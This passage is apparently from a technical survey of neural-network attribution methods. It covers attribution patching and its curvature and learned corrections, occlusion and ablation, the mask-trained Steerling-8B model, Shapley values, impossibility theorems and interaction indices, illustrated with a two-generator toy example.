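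The choice of baseline mattered more. With a black baseline, a black pixel always scores zero, even if the classifier relies on that pixel, because xi − x′i is zero. Averaging over straight-line paths from 16 random-noise baselines ranked first among 15 methods on seven of nine measures. Five of the nine measures alter pixels, so they have off-distribution problems too.

Researchers can also apply the formula to one component at a time, to measure the effect of changing that component alone. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang distinguish this use from changing all attention heads together. If both generators move together, each scores 0.5. If the main generator stays on and only the backup moves, the slope is 0 throughout and the backup scores 0, which is the true effect of removing it alone. With enough points, changing one component at a time recovers the result of activation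 patching, but it is slow. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so ten points per head take 10,240 backward passes for a single prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that each task would take about 25 days on one graphics processor.

### Adding the curvature

Their own correction is cheaper. It keeps the gradient at the starting point and adds the next term of the approximation. The error of attribution patching is

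Δ − Δ̂ = ½·δᵀHδ + remainder

where H is the table of second derivatives of M, and δᵀHδ measures how fast the slope changes in the direction of the patch. For a smooth enough function, the remainder shrinks at least as fast as the cube of the patch's size. H can be far too large to write out, but differentiating the gradient once more gives the product Hδ directly, at the price of one extra backward pass.

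Suppose M(a) = a² and a patch changes a from 3 to 0. The slope at 3 is 6, so the linear estimate of the effect is 6 · (−3) = −18, but the true effect is −9. The second derivative is 2, so the second-order correction is ½ · 2 · (−3)² = 9, which brings the estimate to exactly −9.

The relevant curvature mostly comes from the layers after the patched component. In three model families, Zhang and Wang found that the second derivative through the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the second derivative of the component's own activation function, and almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting with only the activation function's curvature produced errors above 750%, which was worse than no correction.

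The same calculation yields a warning signal, the reliability score:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2·|Δ̂|)

R is the size of the correction as a share of the estimate, and it is 0.5 in the example above. When R is close to 1, the error may be as large as the estimate. Zhang and Wang tested the score on 3,600 attention heads and neurons from Pythia-410M, a small language model. A threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components. Only 36% of the flags were correct, which is tolerable if a flag only prompts a second look.

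A single correction can also overshoot. For M(a) = a³ and a patch from 1 to −1, the true effect is −2. The gradient estimates −6, and adding the curvature term turns this into +6, which has the wrong sign and twice the error. The multi-step version divides the patch into K equal steps and recomputes both terms at the start of each:

Δ̂ = sum over k = 1 to K of [gradient at a(k) · δ/K + δᵀH(a(k))δ / (2K²)], with a(k) = a + (k − 1)·δ/K

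Two steps give 0 and four give −1.5, so the error falls from 8 to 2 to 0.5. This matches the theory, in which doubling the number of steps divides the error bound by four.

Zhang and Wang tested these corrections on models with up to nine billion parameters. In one task, indirect-object identification, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the contrasting prompt swaps a name. In another, the model recalls a fact, and the contrasting prompt has a random token in the third position. The table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, expressed as a percentage of the range of true effects.

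| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated Gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | Too costly |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | Too costly |
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
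| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |

For Llama, the five-step correction removes 82% of the error on the indirect-object task but only 8% on factual recall. For Pythia-410M, the first step overshoots and more than doubles the error, but after five steps the error is slightly below where it started.

Curvature alone does not easily explain the remaining errors. Integrated Gradients applied to one head at a time should approach the true effect as the number of points grows, but on Pythia its error was 17.26% with 10 points and 18.47% with 35. Something else seems to limit the accuracy there, perhaps in the numerical procedure. This result also weakens one of the paper's selling points, that five correction steps beat 35 points of Integrated Gradients with less than a third of the computation, because 10 points did at least as well as either.

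The generators show another limit. If we treat the pair as one component and patch it from (1, 1) to (0, 0), the one-step correction adds nothing, because the second derivative is zero. With five steps, the estimated fall is 0.8, much closer to the true fall of 1, but only because the slope is sampled at more places. The error bound doesn't apply here, because it assumes a function without corners.

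In the softmax example, one correction step raises the estimated fall from 0.0005 to only 0.003, while the true fall is 0.5. But the reliability score is about 5, a correct sign that the estimate is untrustworthy.

GIM, a method by Edin and colleagues, changes how gradients pass through softmax, because the ordinary gradient tends to underestimate effects there. Zhang and Wang found it significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks, as measured by the top five heads. On GPT-2's indirect-object task, its error was 54.71%. But in a smaller comparison covering all the heads of Pythia-410M, it cut the typical error from 4.4% to 2.6%. Edin and colleagues designed GIM to find the connections in a circuit, which circuit benchmarks test separately, so a poor result on individual heads doesn't show that it fails to find those connections.

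### Learning the errors from a few measurements

Errors that remain after calculus-based corrections may still follow a pattern. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) run activation patching on a few components, use the results to learn how attribution patching errs, and then adjust its estimates for the components they haven't patched. They call the method Guided-AP.

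On a single prompt, many components' errors have the same sign, and Guided-AP uses this to correct its estimates. It sorts the components into eight groups by the size of their estimates, then patches a sample from each group to measure the errors. If the median error in the sample is an underestimate of 0.02, it adds 0.02 to the estimate for every unmeasured component. It uses the rest of the budget to measure the components with the largest estimates exactly.

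The natural alternative is to use all the exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates and leave the other estimates uncorrected. On neurons in Gemma-2-9B, with 256 exact measurements per layer, Guided-AP had 17% to 26% less error than this alternative in the same running time. On Qwen3-32B, a larger model, it had 14% to 18% less error. Guided-AP needs a representative sample to correct its estimates. Taking the median error from the largest components instead nearly doubled the error on Gemma in two of three tasks, because the errors in the estimates for large components differ from those for the rest.

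The second version measures components on a set of calibration prompts, then adds each component's average error to its average estimate on later prompts. For factual recall, this cut the error of the averages by 75% to 79% on two Qwen models, with no exact measurements on the later prompts. The curvature correction helped least on this same task. The models and error measures differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a component's errors on factual recall are consistent across prompts even when they can't be predicted from the curvature at the starting point.

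Learned corrections can fail without any sign of it in the estimate. On the indirect-object task, the same procedure raised the error of Qwen2.5-7B's averages by 52%. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias, because the calibration measurements were skewed towards prompts on which a component's estimate was large. Calibration also takes computing time. Where the correction helped, the time it saved was projected to match the calibration time only after 500 to 2,700 prompts, so someone studying a handful of prompts would do better to measure more components directly.

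### Good enough to screen components?

Defenders of linear estimates can reply that even inaccurate estimates are useful if they put the right components on a shortlist for real patching. Kramár and colleagues recommend attribution patching for this purpose. They found that it clearly outperformed the other fast methods they tested, and they provide a way to bound the probability that an important component is still missing from the shortlist. Syed, Rager and Conmy report in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2024) that attribution patching beat all existing methods of finding circuits automatically, using two forward passes and one backward pass.

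Zhang and Wang's results support this reply for some tasks. On GPT-2's indirect-object task, the 20 heads with the largest estimates included 19 of the 20 with the largest true effects. Correcting the estimates added the missing head but barely changed the overall ranking.

A head that attribution patching ranks just below the cut-off can still be important. L4H11, a head in GPT-2, belongs to the circuit that earlier researchers identified for this task. It ranks 7th of 144 heads by true effect but 27th by estimate, because attribution patching gives its effect as 0.174 when the true value is 0.765. A researcher who patched only the top 20 by estimate would not test it. The one-step correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, and the head's reliability score of 1.32 is well above the threshold for rechecking.

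The case for screening is much weaker for factual recall. Across three models, the five heads with the largest estimates included only 31% to 47% of the true top five, compared with 78% to 88% for indirect objects in four models. Lengthening both lists to ten heads hardly helped. A much longer shortlist might help, but it would require more real patches.

So the reply holds where the estimates have passed a check on the task at hand, which requires only a modest number of exact patches. Correcting only the doubtful estimates is also practical. On GPT-2, Zhang and Wang applied the one-step correction only to components with high reliability scores and got 97% of its benefit with 28% of the compute.

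All these corrections aim to reproduce the results of activation patching one component at a time, so they share its flaws. If a patch creates an off-distribution activation, a perfect correction reproduces the network's odd response to it. The corrections also can't capture joint effects. At (1, 1), the estimated and true effects of removing either generator alone are both 0, so there is no error to correct. But removing both generators stops the machine, and a researcher who ranked parts by their individual effects would discard both.

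## Removing or replacing parts and watching the output

Removal methods take out part of a network's input or activations, run the network again, and record how the output changes. They need no linear approximation, because the network computes the effect of the change, however large it is. But a network can't run with missing values, so every method has to replace what it removes, and the choice of replacement affects the result.

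### Three choices behind 26 methods

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 explanation methods by how they remove features, which model behaviour they measure, and how they summarise each feature's influence.

To remove features, a method needs a rule F(S) that gives a prediction when only the features in a set S are available. The rule can replace the missing features with a common baseline, such as zeros, a blurred copy of the image or values from other examples, or with realistic content from a generative model.

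The measured behaviour is usually the model's prediction, such as its score for "dog", but it can also be the model's accuracy on one example or a whole dataset. This choice can reverse the sign of a feature's importance score. If a feature pushes the model towards a wrong answer, removing it lowers the score for that answer but makes the model more accurate.

With d features there are 2^d possible sets S, which is over a million for 20 features. No user could read the results for all of these sets, so each method condenses the results into a list of scores or a single set of important features.

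| Method | Removal | Behaviour | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Zeros | Prediction | Effect of removing each feature alone |
| RISE | Zeros | Prediction | Average output when a feature is kept |
| Meaningful Perturbations | Blurring | Prediction | Small set whose removal lowers the output |
| FIDO-CA | Generative model | Prediction | Small set that keeps the output high |
| Permutation test | Values from other examples | Error over a dataset | Effect of removing each feature alone |

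The three choices are independent. Covert and colleagues built and compared more than 60 new methods by mixing them.

### Occlusion, random masks and learned masks

Occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced in 2014, covers one patch of an image with zeros, runs the network, and subtracts the new output from the original. It then restores the patch and covers the next. An image divided into 196 patches takes 197 runs, one for the intact image and one for each patch. In the generator example, switching off either generator leaves the power at 1, so occlusion gives both a score of 0.

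RISE, by Petsiuk and colleagues (2018), removes many features at once. It makes masked copies of the input, dropping each feature with probability one half, and runs the network on every copy. A feature's score is the average output over the copies that kept it. The output is 1 for every copy that keeps either the main generator or the backup, so both score 1.

RISE scores are meaningful only in comparison with each other. If the machine had a third input, a warning lamp with no effect on the power, the lamp would score 0.75, because the machine runs in three of the four on-off combinations of the generators. Subtracting the average output over the copies without the feature would correct this, giving the lamp 0 and each generator 0.5. Covert and colleagues point out that this difference is the Banzhaf value, a measure of voting power.

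Fong and Vedaldi's Meaningful Perturbations (2017) searches for a small region R whose removal lowers the output as far as possible. It minimises

f(x with R removed) + λ · (size of R)

where λ is a penalty that keeps the region small. With λ = 0.1, removing neither generator costs 1, removing one costs 1.1, and removing both costs 0.2. The best mask therefore covers both generators, and finds the joint dependence that occlusion misses. With λ above 0.5, the best mask covers nothing.

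Checking all 2^d masks would take too long, so in practice the method lets each feature be partly removed and searches over these continuous values. This can bring back the problem with gradients. When both generators are at full power, turning them down slightly has no effect on the output but adds to the penalty, so a search that starts there and follows the gradient will go back to removing nothing.

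### Zero, mean, resampled and optimal values

Components need a replacement value too. In a transformer, every component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later components read.

*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that setting even an irrelevant component's activation to zero can disrupt later, relevant components by giving them inputs unlike those they normally receive. Replacing the activation with its average is less disruptive because it preserves the part of the component's output that is the same for every input. When the researchers cut a model down to the parts needed for one task, they had to keep more components to maintain good performance if they replaced the removed activations with zeros rather than averages.

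Resampling is activation patching with the other input picked at random.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead replaces the component with the constant that keeps the model's performance as high as possible. It finds this constant by gradient descent, the procedure used to train networks. Zero, mean and resampled values also remove all of the component's information about the current input. If they reduce performance more than the best constant does, the extra loss must come from the replacement value itself. The paper finds that this extra loss accounts for most of the effect measured with the older methods.

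A variation on the generator example shows the difference. Suppose the backup always supplies half a unit and the main generator is on half the time, so the machine receives 1 unit when the main generator is on and 0.5 when it is off. We then replace the main generator's setting and measure the average squared error in the power.

| Replacement | Value | Resulting power | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
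| Zero | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Resampled | 0 or 1 at random | 0.5 or 1 | 0.125 |
| Optimal | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.0625 |

If we don't know whether the main generator is on, the best possible guess is 0.75, with an error of 0.0625. That is half the error in the first three rows, and the replacement causes the other half.

The optimal constant may be a value the component never takes. The main generator, for example, is never a quarter on. The constant is also chosen to suit the average over a dataset, so it can be a poor fit for explaining a single output.

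### What a change in output is supposed to prove

Covert and colleagues trace removal to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which infers a cause by comparing two cases that are alike in every respect but one. Applied to a network, the reasoning needs three premises:

1. Removal deletes the feature's information and does nothing else.
2. The network's response to the altered input reflects how it handled the original.
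3. If the output changes, the network used the part, and if the output stays the same, it did not.

All three can fail.

### The replacement carries information

An image classifier processes a black patch as black pixels, not as missing data. For example, painting over the left-hand strokes of a handwritten 8 turns it into a good 3. The score for "8" then falls partly because the image has lost evidence for an 8 and partly because it now looks like a different digit. Similarly, in a table of loan applicants, an income of zero means that the applicant earns nothing, not that the income is unknown.

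Some methods also leave some of the original information in place. Covert and colleagues require F(S) to have the same value whatever values the removed features had. Blurring breaks this rule, since a large object such as a mountain is still recognisable when blurred. LIME's version for tables breaks it too, because it draws a replacement that differs from the original value, so the replacement depends on that value.

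The natural fix is to average the prediction over plausible values of the missing features, given the ones that remain. Covert and colleagues prove that only this rule is consistent with both the laws of probability and the distribution of the data. Filling with zeros is consistent only with data in which the feature is always zero. The exact average is usually impractical to compute, so FIDO-CA approximates it by filling in the missing features with a generative model. According to Covert and colleagues, Agarwal and Nguyen added generative infilling to occlusion, Meaningful Perturbations and LIME in 2019 and saw improvements on many measures.

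But infilling can put back the information that the researcher meant to remove. For example, suppose a model's output equals the setting of the main generator, and the model ignores an indicator lamp in the data that always matches the generator. If the researcher removes the generator's setting, the generative model will restore it from the lamp. The output doesn't change, so the only input the model uses gets a score of 0. Replacing the setting with zero would have given it the correct score of 1. Infilling measures what a feature adds to the information in the other features, so its scores depend on the data as well as the model. Such scores may help a doctor choose which tests to order, but they are a poor guide to what the model computes.

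### The network has never met the altered input

Training shapes a network's behaviour on inputs like those in the training data. Two networks could agree on every natural photograph and still respond differently to photographs with black squares in them. Occlusion would then give different explanations for the same predictions, because of behaviour that never arises in ordinary use.

Drawing replacements from real inputs reduces this problem, because each value is then one that the feature or component actually takes. The combination of values may still be unrealistic, such as a five-year-old with a mortgage. The closely matched prompts used in activation patching make such mismatches less likely.

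Another reply is to train a model to handle missing features. Researchers can train a second model, called a surrogate, to reproduce the original model's predictions from incomplete inputs. Covert and colleagues prove that, for suitable measures of error, a perfectly trained surrogate gives exactly the average over plausible values described above. It therefore has the same weakness with correlated features, and any errors in the surrogate become errors in the explanation. Researchers can also hide features while training the original model, so that it learns to treat a particular symbol as "missing". The altered inputs then resemble its training data, but researchers have to decide to do this before or during training.

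### Other parts make up for the missing one

Occlusion gives both generators a score of 0 because either one is enough without the other. Covert and colleagues describe the same problem with correlated features, which can each score near zero when removed alone even if they matter a great deal as a group.

Language models compensate in a similar way. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) studied factual recall by measuring how much each layer directly contributed to the logit of the model's most likely next token, before and after ablating one attention layer. After the ablation, another layer's contribution changed to make up for the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and would be an obvious cause of such compensation.

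A network can compensate for an ablated layer even if it has no backup component to take over. *The Hydra Effect* also found that some late layers reduce the logit of the leading token. Suppose an attention layer and the rest of the network each add 3 to a logit, and a late layer then subtracts half the total, leaving 3. Without the attention layer, the late layer subtracts 1.5 from 3 and leaves 1.5, so ablation measures an effect of 1.5 for a layer that contributed 3.

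The usual remedy is to remove parts together. Removing both generators shows that the pair matters, but dividing the credit between them takes a further rule, such as the Shapley value. It is also hard to know which parts to remove together. *The Hydra Effect* helps somewhat, because it found that ablating one layer affected only a small number of later layers, and those are the natural candidates to remove with it.

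A score of 0 for each generator correctly indicates that the machine could do without that generator, but it doesn't show that the generator was idle. Nor does a nonzero score prove that a component was relevant, since zeroing an irrelevant component can change the output by disturbing the relevant ones. Removal scores are therefore more reliable as evidence of what happens when a part is missing than of what the part was doing.

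### A language model trained with missing words

Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters that Madsen and colleagues described in August 2026, is the most ambitious attempt to make removing parts a valid intervention. They designed its training around their two conditions for faithfulness: an explanation must agree with the measured effects of interventions, and the interventions themselves must be valid.

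Steerling-8B learns to fill in missing tokens, whereas most language models learn to predict the next word and are not trained on text with gaps. Training replaces anywhere from a few percent to nearly all of the tokens, chosen at random, with a special mask token, and the model predicts the originals from the rest. The mask comes to mean "no information at this position", which makes it a baseline the model has been trained on. When the team later trained the model to follow instructions, they masked users' messages as well as the answers, so that removing a word from a prompt would still be valid.

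The team also added a concept module just before the output. It splits the model's final internal state into 33,732 named concepts (such as topics and writing styles), 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model learns on its own, and a remainder. An automated system labelled the training text with the named concepts. The step from this state to the logits is linear, so each logit is exactly the sum of the contributions from the concepts and the remainder.

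The main training run covered 1.2 trillion tokens and took about 21 days on 320 graphics processors. A second run added 150 billion tokens.

#### How faithful its explanations are

If someone changes a concept's strength in the module and holds the remainder fixed, the logits change by exactly the predicted amount, by construction. This result is weaker than it sounds because the remainder is defined as whatever the concepts leave out, so the sum would be exact even if the concepts were meaningless. It also describes only the final step and doesn't explain how the earlier layers produce those concepts.

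The share of the output that passes through concepts instead of the remainder is more informative. It was 87.6% after the second run and 89.3% after instruction training. However, this share includes unnamed concepts, so it doesn't show how much of an output a person could explain using the labels.

An early failure supports the case for validity. The team tried to steer the model by adding a concept's direction to its internal state, which had not been done during training. About a third of the concepts never became active in the module at any strength they tried. The team then added short training phases with such injections. In a controlled comparison, these phases raised the average score for expressing the chosen concept from 1.21 to 1.24 out of 2, and the score for text quality from 0.99 to 1.14.

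The evidence for word scores is thinner. Madsen and colleagues define a word's importance as the change in the output when the mask replaces it, but they calculate the scores with Integrated Gradients, using the mask as the baseline. They argue that the path from mask to word stays within states the model was trained on. The mask is a valid baseline, but the model was trained only on whole words and whole masks, not the blends between them. None of the paper's four interpretability metrics tests whether the scores predict the change in output from masking a word, although this would be simple to test on this model.

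#### What it cost in performance

| Model | Average over seven benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 |

Before instruction training, Steerling-8B scored about 11% below the average of the other six models, which all used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. The models also differ in their data and design, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of interpretability on performance. Like Steerling-8B, LLaDA learns by filling in masked tokens. It scored slightly higher than LLaMA3, which suggests that masking need not lower performance much.

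Too much masking harmed the model. During the main run, the average share of masked tokens rose from 20% to 80%. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, peaked about halfway through and then fell by roughly a quarter. In brief follow-up runs from the same checkpoint, varying the share evenly gave an MMLU score of 41.6%, compared with 28.0% for heavy masking.

Forcing every prediction through the concepts also hurt performance. In a trial with a smaller model, dropping the remainder lowered accuracy from about 36% to 31% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages. The team kept the remainder because it made the model better, even though it made the explanation less complete.

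In 2024, Madsen proposed masking during fine-tuning, which is an option for existing models. But fine-tuning changes the model, so the explanation then describes the new version, not the one that made earlier decisions.

### The number of runs

Removing parts takes far more computation than a gradient, which needs only one forward run and one backward pass, and each remedy for the method's weaknesses adds more.

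| Method | Runs for d parts | With 1,024 attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| Remove each part alone | d + 1 | 1,025 |
| The same, averaged over 10 replacements | 10d + 1 | 10,241 |
| Remove every pair | d(d − 1)/2, plus the original | 523,777 |
| Remove every possible set | 2^d | About 10^308 |

RISE and Meaningful Perturbations would both need the last row for an exact answer. RISE instead uses a sample of masks, and its scores become less noisy as the sample grows. Learning a mask requires running the network, and usually a backward pass, at every step of the search. Generative infilling also requires running the generative model, and optimal ablation requires a small training procedure for each component.

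This is the computation needed to explain one output. Studying hundreds of prompts takes hundreds of times as much, which is why many researchers return to gradients, at least to decide which parts are worth removing.

Covert and colleagues expect more researchers to train a separate model to produce the explanations. CXPlain, for example, calculates removal scores for a set of examples and trains a model to predict them for new inputs in a single run. This moves most of the computation to training, but the new scores are predictions, and checking them still requires removing the parts and watching the output.

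## Additive scores and interactions between features

An attribution condenses the outputs for every combination of features into one score per feature. This loses no information if each feature adds a fixed amount to the output regardless of the others, because the output for any set of features is then the sum of their scores. When features interact, no list of single scores can reproduce every output, and a method needs a rule for dividing joint effects among the features.

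### The Shapley value

The most widely used rule is the Shapley value, which Nair and colleagues used to choose reasons for refusing credit. It comes from Lloyd Shapley's 1953 work on dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Lundberg and Lee applied it to machine-learning models in 2017 under the name SHAP. Let v(S) be the output when only the features in the set S are present, and let n be the number of features. The Shapley value of feature i is

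φi = sum over all sets T without i of [|T|! · (n − |T| − 1)! / n!] · [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)]

The first bracket is the fraction of all feature orders in which exactly the features in T come before feature i. The second is what feature i adds when the features in T are already present. The formula therefore averages what feature i adds over every order.

The main generator and the backup can start in either order. Whichever starts first adds 1 unit of power, and the other then adds 0. Averaged over the two orders, each generator gets a score of 0.5, and the two scores add up to the 1 unit gained by switching both on.

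All of this depends on how one removes features to compute v(S), which Sarpong and Commey say is often the most consequential choice in the method. Replacing the removed features with typical values and replacing them with values that fit the remaining features give the same Shapley values only if the features are independent.

### Three machines with the same scores

The Möbius terms record the joint effects before anyone divides them. There is one term for each set of features:

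m(S) = sum over all subsets L of S of (−1)^(|S| − |L|) · v(L)

For a single generator, this is the power it supplies alone, so m({x1}) = 1 and m({x2}) = 1. For the pair, it is the power from both, minus the power from each alone, plus the power from neither, which is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The term is negative because the generators together supply 1 unit less than the sum of what each supplies alone, which means that they are substitutes.

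The Möbius terms of a set and all its subsets add up to the exact output for that set, so the full list loses no information. The Shapley value splits each term equally among the features in its set. Each generator therefore gets its own +1 and half of the −1, for a total of 0.5.

An engine that needs both fuel and a spark gets the same scores, one half for each part, for the opposite reason. Neither part produces any output alone, and together they produce 1. A heater with two elements that each produce half a unit also gets these scores.

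| Machine | m({x1}) | m({x2}) | m({x1, x2}) | Shapley values | Loss from removing one part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either part is enough | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |
| Both parts are needed | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |
| Each part supplies half | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last column shows whether one part can be switched off for repairs, which can't be determined from the Shapley values.

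Comparing these three machines by their Shapley values would show no difference between them. *Shapley in Context* (2026) nevertheless concludes that Shapley values are a reliable way to compare features within a language model or the same feature across models. It proves that, with a fixed baseline, they satisfy a set of axioms drawn from financial practice. These axioms may well rule out some bad comparisons.

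### Scores and small changes

One might hope that a feature's score at least indicates what happens when that feature changes a little. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for a large group of methods it need not. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

- **Completeness** means, as before, that the scores add up to the change from the baseline's average output.
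- **Linearity** applies when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. Each feature must then get the score it would get from its own function alone.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both.

Two models with a single feature x show the problem at the input x = 1 with baseline 0. Model A computes x, and model B computes the smaller of 3x and 2 − x. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method must give x a score of 1 in both models. But raising x slightly above 1 raises the output of A and lowers the output of B. For linear methods, the example extends to models with many features, because adding functions of the other features leaves the score of x unchanged.

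The general proof likewise fixes an arbitrary behaviour near the input, then adjusts the function further away until the score takes any chosen value. The class of models must be rich enough to contain functions with the chosen behaviour near the input and two linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition. The baseline must also lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood of the input where the behaviour is fixed, as an all-black image usually does.

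Bilodeau and colleagues state the result as a limit on hypothesis tests. Suppose a loan applicant wants to know whether a higher income would raise the model's output, and has a rule for deciding from the score alone. The rule's specificity is the probability that it accepts "yes" when "yes" is true, and its sensitivity is the probability that it rejects "yes" when "no" is true, both taken for the least favourable model. The theorem is

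specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which reaches this limit. No rule can do better, because some pair of models has identical scores but requires opposite answers.

The worst case is a strict standard, so Bilodeau and colleagues also look at averages over simple families of curves. In one family, a·x² − x, a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the baseline values average 0 and their squares average 0.6, the score at x = 1 has the opposite sign to the slope there whenever a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time.

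SHAP satisfies both completeness and linearity, so later papers are wrong to describe this theorem as proving that the two are incompatible. The theorem also doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which is not complete but measures sensitivity perfectly in a small enough neighbourhood.

#### Eight datasets

Trained networks might be better behaved than the functions in the proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. Five were tables (wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and the age of abalone) and three were image collections. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores could predict whether raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

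SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables. On images, every method did about as well as guessing. The image result may be weaker evidence against the methods, since the features were single pixels and people usually read a heat map by region.

Bilodeau and colleagues propose defining the question precisely and then querying the model. To learn whether a feature matters within some range, one can try random values in that range and see if the output changes. If it changes noticeably over a tenth of the range, 22 tries will detect this with probability 1 − 0.9²², or about 90%. The number of tries needed rises steeply when several features vary together. For ten pixels of a watermark, they estimate roughly 20,000 evaluations, assuming a limit on how fast the output can change.

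The theorem doesn't settle whether a particular training method rules out the functions that cause the problem, and the experiments suggest only that ordinary training often doesn't. The theorem concerns small changes, so it doesn't count against using Shapley values to divide the total difference from a baseline. Reporting interactions would not avoid the problem. Models A and B have the same single Möbius term, +1, because that term depends only on the output with x present and with x absent.

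### Rankings that change with retraining

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a different limit, which concerns correlated (collinear) features and models trained more than once. They require a ranking of features by importance to be faithful, stable and complete. A faithful ranking places one feature above another whenever the model's attribution for it is higher. A stable ranking is the same for every retrained model. A complete ranking decides the order of every pair of features. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to scores adding up.

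Suppose the main generator (x1) and the backup generator (x2) always ran together in the training data. One training run might produce the model f = x1 and another f = x2, and both would fit the data perfectly. The Shapley values are (1, 0) for the first model and (0, 1) for the second. A ranking that places one generator above the other and stays the same for both models must be wrong about one of the models.

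The proof is short. It assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, some models rank them one way and some the other. Caraker and colleagues verified it with the proof assistant Lean. They also found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. On a breast-cancer dataset, retraining reversed the order of one pair of features 48% of the time.

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this problem. Even if a score were a perfect guide to one model, it could be a poor guide to the model the next training run would produce. Caraker and colleagues suggest training at least 25 models, averaging their SHAP values and reporting ties, which they say brings reversals below 1%.

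Averaging across models is reasonable for someone who wants to know what a training procedure tends to learn from the data. It is wrong for a lender explaining a refusal, because only one of those models refused the applicant. If one model relies on income and another on debt, their rankings ought to differ. The theorem does not rule out a faithful ranking for a single fixed model, except that ties must be broken when two features have the same score, such as 0.5.

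The theorem also doesn't establish how large the problem is. Gradient-boosted trees add up many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. For these models, Caraker and colleagues derive a formula for how strongly a model favours one of two correlated features. At a correlation of 0.9, the formula predicts a ratio of 5.3, but the measured ratios were between 1.3 and 2.5. For neural networks, the result depends on whether training produces models with opposite rankings. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that their extension to very wide networks is a conjecture.

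### Reporting the interactions

An explanation can include the −1 that the generators' scores don't show. With many features, though, the full list of Möbius terms is as long as the list of outputs, so most methods stop at pairs or triples and need a rule for the larger terms they leave out.

The Shapley interaction index of a pair averages its joint effect over different sets of features already present:

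v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

With two generators, T can only be the empty set, and the index is −1. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) introduced a version called SHAP interaction values, which splits each joint effect equally between two cells of a table. For the generators, the two shared cells each contain −0.5 and each generator's own cell contains +1, so each row still adds up to 0.5.

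Adding a third generator that can also power the machine alone shows why the choice of index matters. The first two generators have a joint effect of −1 when the third is off, but none when it is on, because the machine then already has all the power it can use. The average over these two cases is −0.5.

| Method | Each generator | Each pair | Total, stopping at pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius terms | 1 | −1 | 0 |
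| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Faith-Shap | 5/6 | −1/2 | 1 |

The correct total is 1. Faith-Shap, which Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar introduced in 2023, is designed to give this total. It assigns scores to single features and small groups so that they reproduce the outputs as closely as possible, while exactly matching the outputs with every feature present and with none. Its predictions are off by 1/6 when one or two generators are on. The other two rows are not mistakes, but adding up their scores gives a meaningless total.

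Integrated Hessians, by Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, is a gradient-based alternative that applies Integrated Gradients to its own scores. It measures interactions using second derivatives along the path from the baseline. These derivatives are zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network, so the method would find no interaction if applied directly to the generator function. Its designers replace ReLU with a smooth approximation, so the explanation describes a slightly different network.

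### Searching for a few large interactions

*More Is Not Always Better* (2026) studies five instruction components that developers add to language-model agents, few enough to test all 32 combinations. It found 183 violations of diminishing returns, cases in which a component helped more when added to a larger set than to a smaller one. Choosing components one at a time by their immediate benefit is therefore unreliable.

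A text of 100 words has about 10^30 subsets and 75 million groups of five words. Searching for interactions in such a text is feasible only if most of them are negligible, and there is some evidence that they are. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of the interactions in language models are relatively large and the vast majority are close to zero.

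#### Decoding masks

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) uses this sparsity to find interactions without trying each group of words. It represents the model's output as a sum of Fourier terms, one for each set of features. The sign of each term depends on whether an even or odd number of its features are present. One can convert these terms exactly into Möbius terms or Shapley values.

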